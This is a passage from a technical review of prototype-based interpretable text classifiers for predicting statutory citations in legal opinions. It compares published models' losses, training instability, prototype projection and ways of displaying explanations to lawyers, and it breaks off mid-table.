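| Han and colleagues | Eight per class | The whole text | Nearest prototype in each class |
| Ley and colleagues | A shared pool, with few active at once | The model's state at each word | Sum of contributions and a residual |

**Tied or free prototypes.** A prototype tied to § 1988 is easy to label because it comes from the section itself or from passages that cite it. A free prototype belongs to no label and can represent something that several labels share. Many federal statutes besides § 1988 allow the winning side to recover its fees, so one free prototype could represent fee requests in general. The user would then need the class weights to see which provisions it supports. The model of Nareti and colleagues has hidden layers between prototypes and labels, so it has no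 such weights, and they call it "semi-interpretable". They describe each prototype with a summary that the language model Gemini writes from the nearest snippets, but a lawyer couldn't look up or cite that summary.

Ley and colleagues also leave their prototypes unprojected, for a reason specific to language models. They regard the centre of a cluster as more representative than any one example, because the training text shows only one next word at each position although many others could have followed. The argument applies to some extent in law, since a judge could often have cited other authorities for the same point. But a lawyer needs a document to check, which is a strong reason to accept the small distortion that projection causes.

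Van Aken and colleagues consider it a limitation that they use only one prototype per diagnosis, because most diseases look different in different groups of patients. They suggest using several, and perhaps initialising some from the medical literature, much as a provision prototype is initialised from the statute. The same reasoning supports using several prototypes for a statutory section with several uses.

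The evidence on how the number of prototypes affects accuracy is mixed. Han and colleagues tested between 1 and 32 prototypes per class. Their main measure was the average share of human and machine texts that the model identified correctly, which was 94.5% with one prototype, 95.1% with eight and 94.4% with 32. Xie and colleagues saw accuracy rise until their model had about 1,000 prototypes in total, roughly the number of dimensions in the encoder's embeddings. At that size, the prototypes may act more like extra features than like examples for a person to read. Rare provisions may also have too few opinions to fill five useful clusters.

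van Aken and colleagues point out that the embedding of a whole text with many labels tends to fall between the prototypes of all of them, which blurs the features of the rare ones. Their notes have 11 diagnoses on average, from a list of 1,266. For each diagnosis, their model learns which words matter and gives every word in the note a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted sum of the word vectors is an embedding specific to that diagnosis, which the model compares with the diagnosis's prototype. The published formula for the probability is the logistic function of minus the distance between the embedding and the prototype, so the probability can't exceed 0.5. This doesn't matter for ranking patients by risk, which is what their main measure tests.

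That measure is the chance that a note with a given diagnosis ranks above a note without it, averaged over diagnoses. It rose from 81.9% for an ordinary prototypical network to 86.9% for the full model. Much of the gain came from shortening the embeddings from 768 numbers to 256, because the model scored 83.6% with the longer embeddings.

The blurring problem also applies to the legal model, whose input can mix passages about several provisions. If an opinion on police misconduct ends with a fee award, its single embedding has to be close to prototypes for both § 1983 and § 1988. A separate embedding for each provision would let the § 1988 prototypes respond mainly to the sentences on fees, and could also show the lawyer which sentences those were. The extra computation would be modest compared with the medical model's, because there are 45 or 100 labels instead of 1,266.

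Nareti and colleagues instead split each sentence at punctuation such as commas and semicolons, so "The view was breathtaking, but the staff was rude" becomes two pieces. Legal sentences are harder to split this way. Section 1988 allows a court to award "the prevailing party, other than the United States, a reasonable attorney's fee". Cutting at the commas would separate the prevailing party from both the exception and the fee. Whole sentences, or the words a model learns to select for each provision, seem safer units for law.

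On the hotel reviews, Nareti and colleagues' model reached a macro-F1 of 87.2, the same as an ordinary classifier built on its encoder, while Xie and colleagues' model reached 62.4. This gap provides little evidence about parts versus wholes, because the weaker model's balanced accuracy was 49.9%, about what a system would get by giving the same answer for every review, and its original version can choose only one class per text. A design for single labels evidently needs substantial changes before it can predict several citations at once.

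Han and colleagues start their prototypes at k-means centres and report 95.1%, compared with 94.5% from random positions. On hotel reviews, however, Nareti and colleagues found that random positions worked better than k-means centres. They suggest that the greater variety early in training prevents the model from settling too soon. van Aken and colleagues start each prototype at the average of its class, which halved the training steps they needed compared with a random start.

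These results come from different tasks and don't identify a best method for legal text. Luo and colleagues suspect that the starting centres of k-means caused much of the instability they saw in training. The starting centres can also affect which passages become prototypes and are shown to the lawyer. Researchers could check this by repeating the clustering from several random starts and counting how often the same passages are selected. If the examples for § 1988 change from run to run, a lawyer shouldn't treat any one of them as the model's typical case.

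## Training the layer and measuring its cost in accuracy

An encoder trained only to predict citations may not arrange its embeddings around prototypes. Luo and colleagues therefore add four terms to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Training must balance these terms against predicting citations correctly, so a prototype layer may reduce accuracy. In their experiments, precedent prototypes alone left accuracy almost unchanged. When they pulled passages towards the text of the statutes, accuracy rose on one set of labels and fell on the other.

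### The terms of the loss

With the coefficients that Luo and colleagues report, the loss for one passage is

loss = E + 0.10 A − 0.0005 B + 0.001 C + 0.10 T

Here h is the passage's embedding, p and q are precedent prototypes, and d is the embedding of a provision's text.

| Term | Formula | Effect of reducing the loss |
|---|---|---|
| E, classification error | Average of −log(probability given to the right answer) over all provisions | Raises the probability of cited provisions and lowers the rest |
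| A, pull towards the right label | Smallest ‖h − p‖² among prototypes of provisions the passage cites | Moves the passage towards a prototype that shares its label |
| B, push from other labels | Smallest ‖h − p‖² among prototypes of provisions it doesn't cite | Moves the passage away from the nearest wrong prototype |
| C, spread | Sum of max(0, cos(p, q) − s_max) over pairs of prototypes for the same provision | Moves near-duplicates apart |
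| T, pull towards the statute | Smallest ‖h − d‖² among the texts of provisions it cites | Moves the passage towards the statute's wording |

In the invented fee request from the worked example above, the correct answers are "yes" for § 1988 and "no" for § 1404. The model gave these answers probabilities of 0.97 and 0.90, so E is about 0.07. The nearest § 1988 passage lies at a squared distance of 0.2, which adds 0.02, and the § 1404 passage at 0.5 subtracts a negligible 0.00025. C is zero because each provision has only one precedent prototype. The text of § 1988 lies at a distance of 1.0, which adds 0.10. This distance to the statute accounts for more than half of the total of 0.19, so training keeps moving the passage towards the statute's wording even though the prediction is already right.

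The coefficients are in doubt. Luo and colleagues say they took the weights for A, B and C from the graph network of Zhang and colleagues, but that paper gives 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. Compared with those values, the legal model's push away from wrong labels is a hundred times weaker and its spread term ten times weaker. The legal paper also gives no value for the threshold s_max, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.3, or for an extra coefficient that multiplies all three terms (taken as 1 here).

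When a passage cites several provisions, A and T count only the nearest prototype belonging to any of them. A passage that cites both § 1983 and § 1988 can therefore satisfy A by moving close to a § 1983 prototype, and only the classification error draws it towards § 1988. The problem couldn't arise in the original network, which gave each graph a single label. One could fix it by computing the pull separately for each cited provision and averaging the results.

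Between the clusterings, which happen every five epochs, training adjusts the encoder, the class weights and apparently the prototypes too.

### Accuracy with and without prototypes

The table gives macro-F1 and then micro-F1. All models read two sentences on either side of each citation.

| Model | 20 labels, mostly procedural | 45 non-procedural labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.9 / 71.1 | 69.5 / 74.9 |
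| Precedent terms only | 69.0 / 72.9 | 69.3 / 74.4 |
| Precedent and provision terms | 73.2 / 73.4 | 65.9 / 71.4 |
| Prototypes added to a frozen encoder | 66.9 / 69.2 | 64.0 / 72.4 |

With the precedent terms alone, macro-F1 is within 0.2 points of ordinary fine-tuning on both sets. Adding the pull towards the statutes raises macro-F1 to 73.2 on the 20-label set and lowers it to 65.9 on the 45-label set.

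Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of citation. Passages that cite a procedural rule tend to share the rule's vocabulary, as a fee request does with § 1988, so pulling them towards the statute's text brings the right passages together. An argument under a substantive provision may share little wording with it, and the same pull would then move the passage away from others that make the same argument.

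This explanation is sensible, but the two label sets also differ in size, how rare their provisions are, and which documents they include. The 20-label set contains five substantive provisions, and the paper doesn't report whether those five gained or lost. The coefficients may also matter, since both runs used 0.10 for the statute term and a smaller value might have avoided the loss on substantive provisions. C also grows with the number of labels because it is summed over pairs, not averaged. Training one model on all 100 provisions and reporting the change for each would separate these explanations much better.

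In the frozen-encoder test, Luo and colleagues found prototypes in the embeddings of an encoder that had already learned to predict citations, then trained only the final layer. Macro-F1 was 2.0 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning on the 20 labels and 5.5 points lower on the 45, so attaching a prototype layer to a finished classifier does lower accuracy. The frozen version scored 6.3 points below the full prototype model on the 20 labels but only 1.9 points below it on the 45.

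Luo and colleagues conclude that reorganising the embeddings with their loss adds between 1.0 and 6.3 points of F1. The lower figure seems to be an error. They report a micro-F1 of 72.4 on the 45 labels for the model with a frozen encoder and describe this as a drop of 1.0, but the full model scored 71.4, so either the score is a misprint or freezing the encoder helped. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the full model has both the extra loss terms and an encoder that can adapt to the prototype layer. Training the encoder with the prototype layer but with all four extra loss coefficients set to zero would show how much the extra terms contribute.

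The frozen model reached a macro-F1 of 66.9 on the 20 labels, but Luo and colleagues suspect that its prototypes sit in arbitrary places and that its final layer learns spurious patterns of distance. A respectable score therefore doesn't show that the prototypes represent anything a lawyer would recognise.

### What a single run leaves open

Every legal figure above comes from one training run. A second run would give somewhat different scores, because neural networks start from partly random weights and are trained on the data in random order. Nobody has measured how much the scores vary between runs for this model.

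Results from other fields suggest that the variation between training runs can be small or large. Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times on random splits of the data. On about 70,000 sentences converted into graphs, the standard deviation of one network's accuracy was 0.5 points without prototypes and 2.4 with them, while another network's stayed between 0.2 and 0.3. On their smaller datasets, the standard deviation reached 6.5. Nareti and colleagues ran their hotel-review model five times and report a standard deviation of 0.15.

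These figures support opposite conclusions about the 4.3-point gain from provision texts. The typical gap between two single runs is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of one. If the legal model varies as little as the hotel model, two runs of the same design would typically differ by about 0.2 points, and the gain is real. If its standard deviation is 2.4, gaps of 3.4 points are ordinary and the gain could easily be luck. The 3.6-point loss on the 45 labels is just as uncertain, and the true difference behind the near-tie with precedent prototypes alone could be a point or two in either direction.

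A single training run also can't show whether the explanations are stable. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) used prototypes to describe how an image classifier distinguished handwritten 7s from 2s. After retraining with the data in a different random order, the classifier separated the two digits with a different combination of prototypes. The opinions shown to a lawyer might also change between runs.

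### Why training becomes unstable

Luo and colleagues attribute the instability to the starting centres of k-means, and it can end in collapse. When the prototypes first enter the loss, their terms can far outweigh the classification error.

The paper doesn't describe the collapse, but the formula suggests how one could happen. The easiest way to bring every passage close to a prototype is to give all passages almost the same embedding. A and T then become very small, but all passages also get nearly the same similarity scores, so the final layer can't distinguish a fee request from a motion to transfer. B should work against this, but its coefficient is 200 times smaller than A's. Zhang and colleagues used a ratio of 2 to 1, which they found worked best on a dataset of molecules. B's small coefficient may therefore have contributed to the instability, though this explanation holds only if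 the printed coefficients are correct.

Re-clustering could add to the trouble because k-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily. The third prototype for § 1988 might represent disputes over hourly rates before a re-clustering and settlements after it. Unless the software matches old clusters to new ones, the class weights learned for one prototype will apply to another. Luo and colleagues don't mention such matching.

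They found that even with good starting centres, the model overfits to the prototypes after several updates. Passages keep moving closer to the prototypes and the loss changes accordingly, but the predictions don't improve. They therefore chose the final version by validation macro-F1 rather than validation loss. They don't clearly state whether they chose the ordinary classifier the same way. If they didn't, the comparison slightly favours the prototype model.

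### Alternating updates and a negative prototype

Das and colleagues address some of these problems in PROTOTEX, their network for detecting propaganda. PROTOTEX encodes sentences with BART-large, a general language model, and has 20 prototypes that start at random positions. Its prototype layer computes the squared distance from a sentence to each prototype, and a linear layer without a constant term turns these distances into scores for "propaganda" and "not propaganda".

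The loss has two prototype terms besides the classification error. One moves each prototype towards at least one training sentence, and the other moves each sentence towards at least one prototype. The legal loss has no counterpart to the first term, so if a precedent prototype is never the nearest prototype to any passage, no passage moves it until the next clustering.

PROTOTEX's training alternates between two stages:

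1. It holds the encoder fixed and moves the prototypes towards the sentences.
2. It holds the prototypes fixed and updates the encoder and the linear layer, reducing the classification error and the distance from each sentence to its nearest prototype.

Within each stage, training also alternates between propaganda and ordinary sentences, using only the distances to prototypes of the same class as the sentence. The prototypes and the encoder are never updated at the same time, so each is trained against a fixed target. Nareti and colleagues use a similar scheme, with 10 updates to the prototypes for every 100 to the classifier, and their scores fell when they removed the alternation.

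One of the 20 prototypes is a negative prototype, which represents all sentences without propaganda. Such sentences have little in common except what they lack, so several prototypes for them would probably capture irrelevant topics. A simpler version without the negative prototype or the alternating updates did much worse:

| Model | F1 on propaganda | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BART-large without prototypes | 0.65 | 0.75 |
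| PROTOTEX | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| PROTOTEX without distance normalization | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Simpler version | 0.40 | 0.62 |

A citation model has a similar asymmetry, because the passages that don't cite § 1988 can be about anything. Under the similarity formula of Luo and colleagues, a passage far from every prototype gets similarity scores near zero. Without a constant term, its total is also near zero, and the logistic function turns that into a probability near 0.5 for every provision. The model needs either a constant term that makes "no" the default or a prototype for ordinary legal text with negative class weights. The paper mentions neither. A negative prototype would be hard to illustrate, though, because no single passage is a good example of not citing § 1988.

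### Duplicate prototypes

Distance normalization, the other addition in PROTOTEX, rescales the distances to a common average and spread before the linear layer uses them. Das and colleagues tested its effect by listing the five training sentences nearest to each of 20 prototypes, for 100 entries in all. Without normalization, the entries included only 17 different sentences, so the prototypes were nearly copies of one another. Normalization raised that number to 88, and almost every sentence was listed for only one prototype.

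Zhang and colleagues saw the same failure with molecules. When they left out the spread term, some prototypes for the same class had a cosine similarity close to 1. *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) compares prototypes with short spans of text. Removing its spread term lowered accuracy by between 1.1 and 3.1 points on five datasets of film, product, restaurant, hotel and game reviews.

Duplicate prototypes do more harm to a lawyer than the lost accuracy suggests. If the prototypes behind five matching passages for § 1988 are near-copies, the passages look like five pieces of evidence but amount to only one. Rare provisions are most at risk because they have few passages to draw on. Koulogeorge and colleagues found that accuracy usually dropped sharply when they projected many prototypes onto a small sample of training texts, which they attribute to the prototypes becoming less distinct.

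### Accuracy results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of ordinary text show that prototypes can match a standard classifier, but that the result depends on the task and the encoder. The hotel-review model of Nareti and colleagues matched an ordinary classifier when it used RoBERTa-Large, but it did worse than one with each of the five other encoders they tried:

| Encoder | Macro-F1 without prototypes | Macro-F1 with prototypes | Difference |
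|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 87.2 | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Nomic Embed Text V2 | 83.1 | 81.3 | −1.7 |
| ELECTRA | 86.8 | 84.5 | −2.3 |
| XLNet | 87.0 | 83.9 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.3 | 76.8 | −4.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 84.1 | 78.5 | −5.6 |

On film reviews, which are either positive or negative, all six encoders did slightly better with prototypes. Citation prediction is closer to the hotel task because a passage can cite several provisions. A legal team that adds prototypes to a new encoder should therefore expect some loss of accuracy until its own tests show otherwise, especially with models such as Llama that read text in one direction.

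Wei and Zhu report that their model beats every baseline on seven datasets. On film reviews, it reached 90.3% accuracy, against 84.6% for MPNet, the encoder it uses. But a simple word-count model reached 87.7% there, so the MPNet baseline was weak. On the same collection of film reviews, Nareti and colleagues obtained 93.7% from a standard RoBERTa classifier and 91.1% from Wei and Zhu's model. Comparing a prototype network with a poorly trained classifier can make a loss of accuracy look like a gain.

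Accuracy also depends on whether the examples shown are used in the calculation. PROTOTEX was as accurate as BART-large when it didn't use projection. Koulogeorge and colleagues added projection and a ban on negative class weights to their own version of PROTOTEX, and its accuracy fell by about 3 points on average across five tasks and several encoders. The largest drop was from 77.6% to 63.1%, for the BART-large version on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The same changes improved two other networks by 0.7 and 0.6 points on average. The researchers made both changes together, so it is unclear which one lowered PROTOTEX's accuracy.

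One way to avoid losing accuracy is to leave the main model unchanged and train a separate prototype model to imitate it. *Learning to Explain* (2025) does this for four language models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. On average, the imitation gave the same classification as the original 89.58% of the time. They disagreed in about one case in ten, which is the weakness Rudin identified in explanations fitted after a model is trained.

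### Signs of failure during training

The total loss can fall while the model gets worse, so researchers should record each term separately and inspect the prototypes at every re-clustering. The first column below lists measurements that take little computation. The causes listed are likely but not certain.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated passages have nearly identical embeddings | Collapse, with the pull terms too strong | Lower the coefficients of A and T, or raise that of B |
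| A and T keep falling but validation macro-F1 doesn't rise | Overfitting to the prototypes | Stop earlier and choose the version by macro-F1 |
| Macro-F1 drops after each re-clustering and is slow to recover | Class weights no longer fit the new prototypes | Match old clusters to new ones, or re-cluster less often |
| The five passages nearest to each § 1988 prototype are mostly the same | Duplicate prototypes | Normalize the distances, strengthen C, or use fewer prototypes |
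| Some prototypes are never the nearest to any passage | Unused prototypes | Pull each prototype towards at least one passage |
| Accuracy stays near chance | Learning rate too low for the distance-based layer | Raise the rate for this stage |

*ProtoSemImage* (2026), a study of document classification, reports the last problem. When the researchers kept the pretraining rate, the distance-based classifier still performed near chance at the end of training.

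Researchers should measure macro-F1 immediately before and after the final projection, separately for frequent and rare provisions. A large drop means the real passages are poor substitutes for the learned prototypes. If the drop is confined to rare provisions, giving those provisions fewer prototypes may help more than changing the loss for all provisions.

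## Selecting and displaying the prototypes behind a prediction

A citation model with 45 labels can have 270 prototypes, each of which may raise or lower the score for § 1988, but a lawyer will read perhaps five. The software has to choose those five and find a text to represent each one, since a prototype is only a list of numbers. Koulogeorge and colleagues found that prototype networks for text went wrong at both steps. Three of the four researchers had also built one of the networks they criticise, which Xie and colleagues describe.

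Their evidence comes from film reviews, sentence pairs and cancer abstracts, not from law. But the problems arise after the encoder has processed the text, in steps that a legal model also needs.

### Ranking by distance alone

Both Das and colleagues and Xie and colleagues aim to show the most influential prototypes, but they rank prototypes only by distance from the new text. That ignores the class weights. In the invented fee request described earlier, ranking by distance and ranking by contribution give different results in every position:

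| Position | Nearest first | Largest contribution first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passage citing § 1988 | Text of § 1988 (+2.77) |
| 2 | Passage citing § 1404 | Passage citing § 1988 (+1.79) |
| 3 | Text of § 1988 | Text of § 1404 (0) |
| 4 | Text of § 1404 | Passage citing § 1404 (−1.10) |

If the screen has room for two prototypes, showing the two nearest leaves out the statute, which contributed most to the suggestion. It also includes the passage about moving a case to another district. A lawyer would naturally read that passage as support, but its negative weight made the suggestion less likely.

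Negative weights cause a further problem in networks that pick a single class, because the network can pick a class that no prototype supports. Suppose three classes have totals of −0.2, −3 and −4, and no prototype supports the first. The network still picks it, because the text resembles prototypes that count heavily against the other two. Koulogeorge and colleagues call this negative reasoning. A list of the "most influential" prototypes for the chosen class would then contain none that support it. The legal model makes a separate decision for each provision, so the problem is milder there. Without a constant term, a total can only be positive if at least one prototype supports the provision. But negative weights can still put misleading passages on the screen, and they matter a great deal when a lawyer asks why the model didn't suggest a provision.

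It isn't clear how often ranking prototypes by distance and ranking them by contribution give different results in practice. Koulogeorge and colleagues illustrate the problem with a diagram and an example from PROTOTEX, the propaganda detector, but don't count how often the displayed examples would change. In the network of Xie and colleagues, every weight between a prototype and its own class starts at 1. If training leaves these weights close to 1, the two methods rank the predicted class's own prototypes in nearly the same order. The larger risk is that the list includes a prototype from another class. The problem doesn't arise in the diagnosis model of van Aken and colleagues, which has no class weights. Developers of a legal model could easily measure how often the rankings differ by comparing the five nearest prototypes with the five largest contributors for every passage in the test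 set.

### Text that took no part in the calculation

The second step is to find a text to display for each chosen prototype. During training, a prototype can end up anywhere among the embeddings, and usually no training text lies exactly there. Das and colleagues and Xie and colleagues display the training text whose embedding is nearest. For a sentence about a "feeding frenzy" around a senator, for instance, PROTOTEX retrieves one about people who regard an investigation as a witch hunt. The network compared the new sentence with the prototype, not with the retrieved sentence, although the match between the two sentences looks sensible.

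The word "projection" has been used for two different operations, which makes them easy to confuse. In the bird network of Chen and colleagues, projection overwrites the prototype with the embedding of a real image patch. Xie and colleagues cite that network as a precedent for their own projection step, but their formula only assigns a text to the prototype and leaves its numbers unchanged. A reader can tell which operation a paper uses by checking whether the formula replaces those numbers.

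Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and the embedding of the text displayed for it. That distance would be zero if the model were really comparing the input with the displayed text. It was above zero for every prototype in both networks, on film reviews and on cancer abstracts. The distance was smaller in the diagnosis model, perhaps because each of its prototypes starts at the average of real examples and its training doesn't directly cluster texts around prototypes.

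These distances show a mismatch but are a poor measure of how much it matters to a user. They depend on the scale of the embeddings, so a gap of 2 may be trivial in one network and large in another. The effect also depends on where the new text lies. For example, a prototype might lie at 0 on a line, with its displayed passage and one lawyer's draft at 0.5 and a second lawyer's draft at −0.5. Both drafts are equally far from the prototype, so both get a similarity score of about 3.2. The first draft has the same embedding as the displayed passage, but the second is at a squared distance of 1 from that passage and would score only about 1.4 if compared with it directly. The second lawyer therefore sees a passage that is much less similar to her draft than the score suggests.

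A more useful measure would be how much the contribution changes when the displayed passage's embedding replaces the prototype. In the earlier example of a cluster centre and its nearest real passage, the contribution falls from 1.79 to 1.25. A developer could report this difference for every displayed prototype, in the same units as the score.

### Why removing prototypes doesn't reveal the mismatch

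Xie and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their explanations by setting the class weights of the most similar prototypes to zero and measuring how far the score of the predicted class fell. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only those prototypes.

A test like this can expose a bad ranking. In the fee request, removing the nearest prototype lowers the probability of § 1988 from 0.97 to 0.84. Removing the text of the statute lowers it to 0.67, so the statute matters more to the prediction even though it is further away.

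But the test can't detect that the wrong text is on the screen, because the displayed text never enters the calculation. Removing every displayed opinion, or replacing it with unrelated text, would leave the results unchanged. Researchers first designed this kind of test for explanations that highlight words in the input, where removing the explanation changes what the model reads. Koulogeorge and colleagues conclude that the original results gave a false sense of faithfulness. They add that the test would become meaningful if each prototype were identical to the embedding of its displayed text.

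### Ranking by contribution and restricting the weights

Koulogeorge and colleagues propose three changes. The simplest is to multiply each similarity score by its class weight for the predicted label and show the prototypes with the largest products. This leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged.

They also require all class weights to be positive (in practice, non-negative), so that every prototype on the list supports the label and the largest contributor is unambiguous. For the network of Xie and colleagues, they set every weight between a prototype and another class to zero after training. For PROTOTEX, they replace negative weights with zero each time the network computes a prediction.

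Applying that rule unchanged to a legal model with no constant term would give every provision a probability of at least 0.5, because similarity scores are never negative and positive weights would make every total entering the logistic function zero or higher. In the worked example, removing the negative weights raises the probability of § 1404 from 0.10 to 0.89, so the model would recommend a provision on transferring cases to a lawyer who is asking for fees. A negative constant for each provision would fix this. With a constant of −3, the probabilities become 0.83 for § 1988 and 0.29 for § 1404, and the ranking of the prototypes stays the same.

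Chen and colleagues use a gentler method. After projection, they hold the encoder and the prototypes fixed and retrain only the final layer, penalizing the size of each weight that connects a prototype to a class other than its own. Most of these weights shrink towards zero, but a weight can stay nonzero if it is important for accurate predictions.

For citations, I would keep useful negative weights over a strict ban, except that a ban may be worth testing for its simplicity.

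A display that lists supporting and opposing prototypes separately matches how the model calculates its prediction. The opposing prototypes can help a lawyer see why the model left out a provision she expected.

### Projecting prototypes onto real passages

The third change closes the gap between prototype and text by projecting every prototype after training, as the bird network does.

Projection can change predictions, and Chen and colleagues' theorem offers little practical reassurance. It guarantees a correct prediction only if the correct class leads the runner-up by at least 2m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, a number between 0 and 1, limits how far they may move. The logarithm is never below 0.69, so with five prototypes per class the lead must be at least 6.9, however little the prototypes move. In the worked example, the whole score for §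 1988 is 3.5. The theorem also assumes class weights of exactly 1 and 0 and a single correct class. Many predictions that don't meet these conditions will stay the same after projection, but developers have to measure how many.

Ley and colleagues do not project the prototypes in their language model onto training examples. They rank prototypes by their contribution to each candidate word and show several training contexts near each prototype. They also list the words that a prototype makes more likely, such as "help", "love" and "patience" for one prototype. This list comes directly from the model's weights, so it needs no text to stand in for the prototype. A legal display could similarly list the provisions that a prototype makes more or less likely, alongside the passage.

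### What the changes cost in accuracy

Koulogeorge and colleagues applied their changes to three networks, using up to five encoders and five tasks. The first column of figures below gives the average change in accuracy they report, in percentage points. The second gives the average of the individual scores they print, which differs slightly from the first for two of the networks.

| Network | Reported average | Average of printed scores | Largest loss | Largest gain |
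|---|---|---|---|---|
| proto-lm (Xie and colleagues) | +0.72 | +0.72 | −5.5 | +9.7 |
| PROTOTEX (Das and colleagues) | −2.94 | −3.12 | −14.5 | +2.3 |
| ProtoPatient (van Aken and colleagues) | +0.64 | +0.74 | −4.1 | +4.3 |

The results behind these averages vary widely. More than half of proto-lm's total gain comes from one result, on cancer abstracts with BERT as the encoder. Without it, the average gain is 0.3 points. PROTOTEX lost an average of 5.1 points with BERT, RoBERTa and BART, but only 0.6 with ELECTRA and Llama 2. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its score with BERT fell from 66.7% to 53.0%, little better than guessing.

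Koulogeorge and colleagues suspect that PROTOTEX suffers because it doesn't assign its prototypes to classes before training. The training text nearest a prototype may then belong to a different class from the one the prototype came to represent, in which case projection moves the prototype to the wrong class. The other two networks assign each prototype to a class from the start.

The ban on negative weights may also have contributed to the loss. PROTOTEX feeds distances into its final layer rather than similarity scores, and Koulogeorge and colleagues describe their version as using raw distances too. With positive weights, a prototype then adds more to a class's score the further it is from the input. The network can still classify a review as positive because it is far from the negative prototypes, but the ban is meant to prevent such reasoning by exclusion. Ranking by contribution would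 also favour the most distant prototypes. If the experiments followed the published description, part of the loss comes from combining the ban with raw distances, and converting the distances to similarity scores first would avoid it. Neither explanation accounts for the small losses with ELECTRA and Llama 2.

Projection may even help on unfamiliar text. Koulogeorge and colleagues trained networks on short film reviews and tested them, without further training, on longer reviews and on tweets. The networks with the changes were more accurate, and their advantage grew with the number of prototypes. Applying a citation model trained on judges' opinions to lawyers' drafts involves a similar shift, but nobody has tested whether projection helps there.

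### Checking the legal model

Luo and colleagues don't specify how their software would choose which prototypes to show. They describe explanations based on similarity but don't restrict the class weights to positive values, so a display based on similarity alone would have the ranking problem. Their legal model assigns its precedent prototypes to provisions and converts distances to similarity scores, so it lacks both features that may have hurt PROTOTEX.

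The prototypes stored in Luo and colleagues' model may also no longer match their passages, unless the team made a final projection without reporting it. This is an inference from the published procedure, not a measured fault. If the version with the best validation score came from epoch 13 and the last clustering took place after epoch 10, the model would have been updated about 34,000 times in between on the 20-label set, which has 90,243 training documents processed in batches of eight. The passages' embeddings may have changed little over those updates, since the loss had settled by epoch 10. Zhang and colleagues' graph network carries the same risk, because it projects every 50 epochs and early stopping can select a version between projections.

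The provision prototypes are easier to fix, because the software only has to encode the statute again with the final encoder. A cluster centre that was never projected onto a real passage is harder, because it has no text of its own. The developers should either project it or label it as an average in the display.

The display should also show the encoder's input. For a precedent prototype, this input is the masked sentences around the citations, whereas Luo and colleagues gave their legal experts the full opinions. A lawyer may want the full opinion as well, but the display should mark the part that the model used.

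### A procedure for matching explanation and calculation

These steps adapt the remedies to a citation model with a single linear final layer:

1. Choose the final version of the encoder and stop training it. Turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training and would make the same passage produce different embeddings.
2. Encode the training passages and statutes again. Replace each precedent prototype with the nearest passage that cites its provision, using the same distance as the similarity formula, and save the exact text that the encoder read.
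3. Retrain the final layer with everything else fixed, including a constant for each provision. Compare macro-F1 with the score before projection.
4. For each suggestion, calculate every prototype's contribution and check that the contributions and the constant add up to the model's total.
5. Show the largest positive contributions first and list negative ones separately. Give the combined value of the prototypes left off the screen, so that the lawyer can judge whether the few she sees are enough.
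6. Encode a sample of the displayed passages again. Their distance from the stored prototypes should be zero, apart from rounding.

This kind of explanation shows how the score follows from where the encoder placed the passages, but not why it placed them there. If the car manufacturers' opinion lies close to a lawyer's draft, the cause may be the shared request for fees or a shared stock sentence. The lawyer can't tell which from the explanation, because it displays the same passage and numbers in both cases.

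## Checking how many prototypes account for a decision

A short list of the prototypes that contribute most to a prediction can mislead, because those prototypes may also be compatible with a different prediction, depending on the values of the ones left off. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows how to determine when a list is long enough to rule this out.

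### The same top prototype, a different class

Their example is a network that classifies photographs as showing emperor or royal penguins. Its five prototypes are parts of a bird, and a prototype's activation is its highest similarity score with any patch of the photograph. The last two columns give the activations for two photographs.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | First input | Second input |
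|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For the first input, the emperor score is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal score is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts royal. For the second, the royal score is still 115 but the emperor score rises to 137, so the network predicts emperor. A display of only the most activated prototype would show the royal's beak with an activation of 8 for both inputs.

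### Adding prototypes until the class can't change

A list of prototypes is a sufficient explanation if every input that matches it gets the same prediction. To match, an input must have the listed activations, and no unlisted prototype may have a higher activation than the lowest one on the list. Soria and colleagues build such a list as follows:

1. List the prototype with the highest activation.
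2. Let every unlisted prototype take any value from zero up to the lowest activation on the list.
3. For each rival class, choose the permitted values that help it most. A prototype goes to the top of its range if its weight is larger for the rival, and to zero if its weight is larger for the predicted class.
4. If any rival could now win, add the next most activated prototype and repeat.

With only the royal's beak listed, the other four prototypes can range from 0 to 8. In the worst case for royal, the crests are at 0 and the other three are at 8, so emperor scores 216 and royal scores 120. The neck patch must therefore be added to the list. Its activation of 3 becomes the new limit for the rest, and the worst case is then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so two prototypes are enough. The neck patch counts against the prediction, but it completes the explanation because it shows that the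 emperor's beak can't be above 3.

This test is demanding because it lets each unlisted prototype vary independently. The second input strongly matches both an emperor's beak and a royal's beak, which a photograph of one bird is unlikely to do. The procedure may therefore keep adding prototypes to rule out inputs that don't exist. *MiSS* (2026), a method for explaining classifiers of three-dimensional shapes, uses a looser test. The prediction only has to hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%, when the rest of the input varies at random. This usually allows shorter explanations, but the guarantee depends on how the researchers generate the variations.

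### How many prototypes image networks need

Soria and colleagues trained networks with the bird network's design on seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The last three columns give the average length of a sufficient list.

| Collection | Prototypes at the start | All images | Correctly classified | Wrongly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
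| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
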